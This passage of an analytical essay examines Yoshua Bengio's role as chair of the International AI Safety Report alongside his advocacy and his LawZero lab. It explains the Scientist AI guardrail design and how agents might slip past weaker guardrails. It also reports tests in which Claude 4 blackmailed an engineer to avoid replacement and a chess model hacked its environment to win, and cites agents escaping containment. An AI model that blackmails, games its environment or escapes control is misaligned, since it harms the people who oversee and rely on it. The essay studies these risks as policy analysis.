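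Bengio judged the Paris summit by whether it secured commitments on risk, and by that measure it failed. The French wanted a broad gathering and got one, but its breadth made the outcome less substantive. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique told Euronews that when so many countries draft a text together, they often end up with platitudes. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits and relying on the UN instead.

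The UN panel has since begun work with Bengio as co-chair, which gives him a wider audience than Bletchley did. His dispute with Fu has also moved to the UN. Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026) reports that Chinese officials promoted open-source models as a development tool for poorer countries at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026. Their position combines Fu's case for openness with the French case for participation, and Bengio's warning about misuse is not an answer to the case for participation.

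## Bengio's advocacy, LawZero and the dispute over holding both roles

Bengio has argued for AI regulation throughout his time as chair. Since June 2025 he has also led LawZero, a non-profit that is developing his own technical answer to loss of control over AI. The report's rules don't forbid either activity, but both overlap with the report's subject.

### Essays, letters and a California bill

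On 20 May 2024, three days after the interim report came out, *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", by Bengio and 24 co-authors. Unlike the report, the paper made specific policy recommendations. Bengio and his co-authors wanted large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable future systems, and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. The co-authors included the interim report's scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, and several of its senior advisers.

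*Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay Bengio published in July 2024, answers 13 objections to worrying about advanced AI. His most technical argument is that AI systems may exploit loopholes in their safety rules. Nobody can write down everything an AI system must not do, so people give it a goal and an approximate safety rule. If the system cannot easily reach the goal while obeying every reading of the rule, it will tend to search for a reading that permits a harmful shortcut, much as a company's lawyers look for gaps in a law. More capable systems are better at this search. Legislators can close a gap after a company finds it, but Bengio doubts that people would get many such chances with a system smarter than they are.

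This explains well why written rules fail, but it does not show how bad the failure would be. It also assumes a system that pursues its goal relentlessly, and the interim report had found mixed evidence on whether more capable systems are harder to control.

Another objection is that regulation can wait because human-level AI is decades away. Bengio replied that nobody knows the date, and that most researchers, himself included, had expected ChatGPT's abilities to take decades. Laws and treaties take years to set up, so a government that waits for certainty may have no institutions when it needs them. This is a strong argument for building expertise and legal powers early, but a weaker one for detailed rules, which may suit the wrong technology. Bengio seems to accept this, since he favoured broad principles that leave regulators room to adapt, as in American aviation.

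He also rejected the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite loss should govern how people act. In a survey from December 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%, which is not tiny. Bengio conceded that such figures are subjective and cannot drive policy on their own. They are little more than guesses, but his reply would hold even if the estimate were ten times too high, because the risk would still be 1 in 200.

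Bengio also supported SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to TechCrunch's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab* (2025). The state's governor vetoed it in September 2024. In October 2025, the month of the first Key Update, Bengio signed a public statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that made a demand no edition of the report could have made. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

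### How Scientist AI is meant to work

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to get useful AI without building agents. They argued that an AI system must have intelligence, goals of its own and the means to act to be a dangerous agent, and that removing any one of these should prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities.

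The design has two parts. A "world model" studies data and proposes theories of what caused them. It keeps several rival theories at once and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. An "inference machine" then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how likely Y is. In standard notation, with D for the data and T for a theory, it approximates

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D),

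where the sum runs over all the theories. If the plausible theories disagree about Y, the probability ends up well away from 0 and 1, so the system's uncertainty is visible.

The system would also treat text differently from the way a chatbot does. In an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) gave the example of a job candidate who says "I agree with you". Developers train today's models to imitate such remarks or to please the listener, as an actor might. Scientist AI would record only that the candidate said the words, then look for the cause, which might be real agreement or a wish to get the job. Bengio compared this to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

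Several features are meant to keep the system from developing goals. It has no memory from one question to the next. Each well-posed question has a single correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effect on the world. To rule out self-fulfilling predictions, users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. The preference for short theories also counts against hidden agendas, because ten extra bits of instructions make a theory 2^10, or 1,024, times less probable at the outset.

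The weakness is that a real neural network would only approximate the single correct answer that a perfectly trained system would give. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose ways to estimate the error, but the error could also conceal unwanted behaviour. They also say that how agency might emerge needs more research.

The most immediate use is as a guardrail on AI agents, which takes up the loophole argument from the 2024 essay:

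1. An agent proposes an action, and Scientist AI works out the plausible readings of the safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the action would break at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a set threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

A guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. A guardrail also does not prevent misuse, since someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. Bengio and his co-authors therefore say that their proposal needs laws and treaties as well.

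*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), by other researchers, used Scientist AI as its main example of safety by design and called it the most holistic such framework its authors knew. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal contained no equations. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a team led by Bengio published a formal mathematical safety case in July 2026.

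### LawZero and its funders

Bengio stepped down as scientific director of Mila in March 2025 and launched LawZero on 3 June, with himself as president and scientific director. LawZero had more than 15 researchers. LawZero (2025) named its early donors as the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn (a founding engineer of Skype), Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total raised to over $35 million, according to LawZero.

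Bengio cited two tests among his reasons in *Introducing LawZero*. In one, Anthropic's Claude 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. In the other, a model that was losing at chess hacked the computer to win. Booth (2025) noted in the TIME article *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy* that almost all such evidence came from contrived experiments that "almost beg the AI to misbehave", although reports from real use had begun to appear.

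Booth put LawZero's initial funding at nearly $30 million, compared with the roughly $200 billion that the technology giants had spent on AI the year before. Having less than a six-thousandth of that sum is a problem for LawZero because its guardrail must keep up with the best agents. The short-term plan partly avoids this problem by adapting existing models. But those models are trained with methods that Bengio distrusts, and according to the 2025 paper, a guardrail built on them would not be perfectly reliable.

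LawZero described its non-profit status as protection from market and government pressure, but Bengio told Booth that he wanted to "bring governments into the governance of LawZero". He had OpenAI in mind, which began as a non-profit and later opened a for-profit arm. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because his latest research pointed to a technical solution.

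### Why the roles might fit

Nobody seems to have published a full defence of Bengio being both chair and advocate, but he has supplied part of one. When the UN's scientific panel published its first report in July 2026, he and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, defended its lack of policy recommendations. According to Mila, they wanted the panel to keep to the evidence and keep its work out of politics. The same reasoning applies to the International AI Safety Report. If Bengio's proposals appear only in his essays and speeches, a minister who dislikes them can still use the report.

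The number of contributors also makes it harder for the chair to slant the report. The 2024 rules give him the final decision, although Bengio and colleagues state in the 2026 edition that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, under the chair's leadership. But in practice, a chair who slanted the text would have to do so in front of more than a hundred experts. The senior advisers to the first Key Update included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share much of Bengio's alarm, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic about such forecasts. Government nominees can also have a dissent printed, as Ireland's did.

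Bengio sometimes says when he is not speaking as chair. In an interview with Transformer at the launch of the 2026 report, he was asked whether researchers would learn to align AI with human intentions in time. He said he was answering as a researcher and replied, "I really don't know", adding that he was not confident enough to retire and leave the work to others.

There is also a practical argument in his defense that nobody appears to have made. Most people who know enough to chair such a report have strong opinions about its subject, and many of the others work for AI companies. A chair is easier to check when their opinions are public.

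### Why they might clash

The published complaints about the International AI Safety Report concern its tone and its idea of safety, and no critic appears to have objected in print to Bengio's holding both roles. The closest criticism is of the UN panel. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel gave catastrophic risk more prominence than existing harms without explaining how it had ranked them. They wrote that these emphases "mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members", whom they did not name. They did not doubt anyone's integrity, but said readers could not tell whether the ranking reflected the evidence or the membership.

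The argument also applies to the International AI Safety Report, whose chair has more formal power, including the final say on scope and wording. Bengio did explain in the 2026 foreword why he had narrowed the scope to emerging risks, whereas the critics found no such explanation in the UN report.

LawZero's case for funding depends on the claims that AI agents are dangerous and that existing safeguards are inadequate, both of which the report assesses. Bengio does not stand to profit as a company would, but his reputation and LawZero's income are tied to the report's conclusions. The overlap extends beyond Bengio. Mindermann co-wrote the Scientist AI paper and is listed in the first Key Update as one of two interim leads for the 2026 report. Mila, which houses part of the report's secretariat, incubated LawZero and is now its operating partner.

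Bengio's convictions about AI safety probably led to his role at LawZero rather than the reverse, since he turned to safety research in 2023, two years before LawZero existed. This suggests that he is sincere, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether the report would have described safeguards differently under another chair.

He has also borrowed the report's authority. In his July 2024 essay, he refers readers to "the report" at least seven times, often for evidence to support his own arguments. In his April 2025 talk, he began with the report's findings, stressing that 30 countries had created the panel behind it, and then moved on to Scientist AI and public policy. He was careful in places, telling the audience that models in the escape experiments were "not really escaping". Even so, listeners could easily have given his Scientist AI proposal some of the report's authority.

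### Loss of control and the burden of proof

Comparing the essay with the interim report is one way to test whether Bengio's advocacy influenced the report. In the essay, he wrote that a goal of resisting being switched off "could emerge" as a side effect of innocent goals, and that an AI system with that goal might try to control people or get rid of them. He referred readers to the interim report for the range of opinion on loss of control. The report presented those views without choosing between them.

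The essay and the report differ less on the facts than on who bears the burden of proof. In the essay, which carries only his name, Bengio demands "very strong evidence" from anyone who concludes that there is nothing to worry about. The report sets no such standard, so on this point he kept his advocacy separate from his role as chair.

It worked less well in a sentence of the interim report's conclusion that derived from the precautionary principle an "urgent need" to seek agreement and to spend money on studying and reducing the risks. The principle, that society should guard against severe harm before it is certain, is a rule for making decisions, and a survey of research cannot establish it. The call for spending is also a policy recommendation, though a very general one. The sentence is therefore hard to reconcile with the report's promise of neutrality.

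It is unknown whether Bengio put the principle in the report. It appears in the collective conclusion, not in his chair's note, and none of the government nominees recorded an objection to it. Elsewhere he gives it a much stronger meaning, which a government would not have endorsed by accepting the report's mild version. In the essay, he wrote that applying it worldwide would mean avoiding any experiment with "a non-trivial risk of constructing uncontrolled AGI". In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it "must be applied" to catastrophic risks from AI, and used it to argue for a different path of development.

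### What readers learn about LawZero

Bengio was already using the name Scientist AI in a blog post of February 2024, but he and his co-authors did not publish the full proposal until February 2025, two months after the 2025 report was finished. The interim report had, however, described the gap that Bengio's research is meant to fill. It found that no existing technique provided "quantitative guarantees" of safety for advanced general-purpose AI. The finding was fair, and few experts would dispute it. The second Key Update raises a more delicate problem because it covered safeguards, LawZero's own field, and came out less than six months after LawZero's launch.

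The first Key Update lists LawZero among Bengio's affiliations but does not mention that he runs it, that it is developing its own safeguard, or who funds it.

Tucker and colleagues proposed detailed declarations of interests for the UN panel, and a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside. They noted that the World Health Organization and the European Medicines Agency already publish or require such declarations. A modest version would suit the International AI Safety Report. Bengio could add a paragraph about LawZero's work and donors, and let someone else decide the wording of passages on Scientist AI and rival methods.

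### At the United Nations in 2026

Forty experts from 37 countries produced the UN panel's first report, which Bengio and Ressa presented on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning was that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities.

Twelve weeks later, on 23 September, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called the dangers "real and imminent" and cited recent cases of companies' AI agents escaping containment and launching cyberattacks. He asked for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance and international agreements. Under his proposal, developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe before training it, and again before releasing it.

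In the published text, Bengio mentions neither of the reports he chairs, so he did not claim their authority for these demands. He also does not say that he was speaking only for himself. A sentence saying so would have been useful, because he co-chairs a UN panel and was addressing the UN's most powerful body. He then asked governments to work together on "technical solutions that make AI safe by design". LawZero describes its own work in almost the same words, but he does not name it in the speech.
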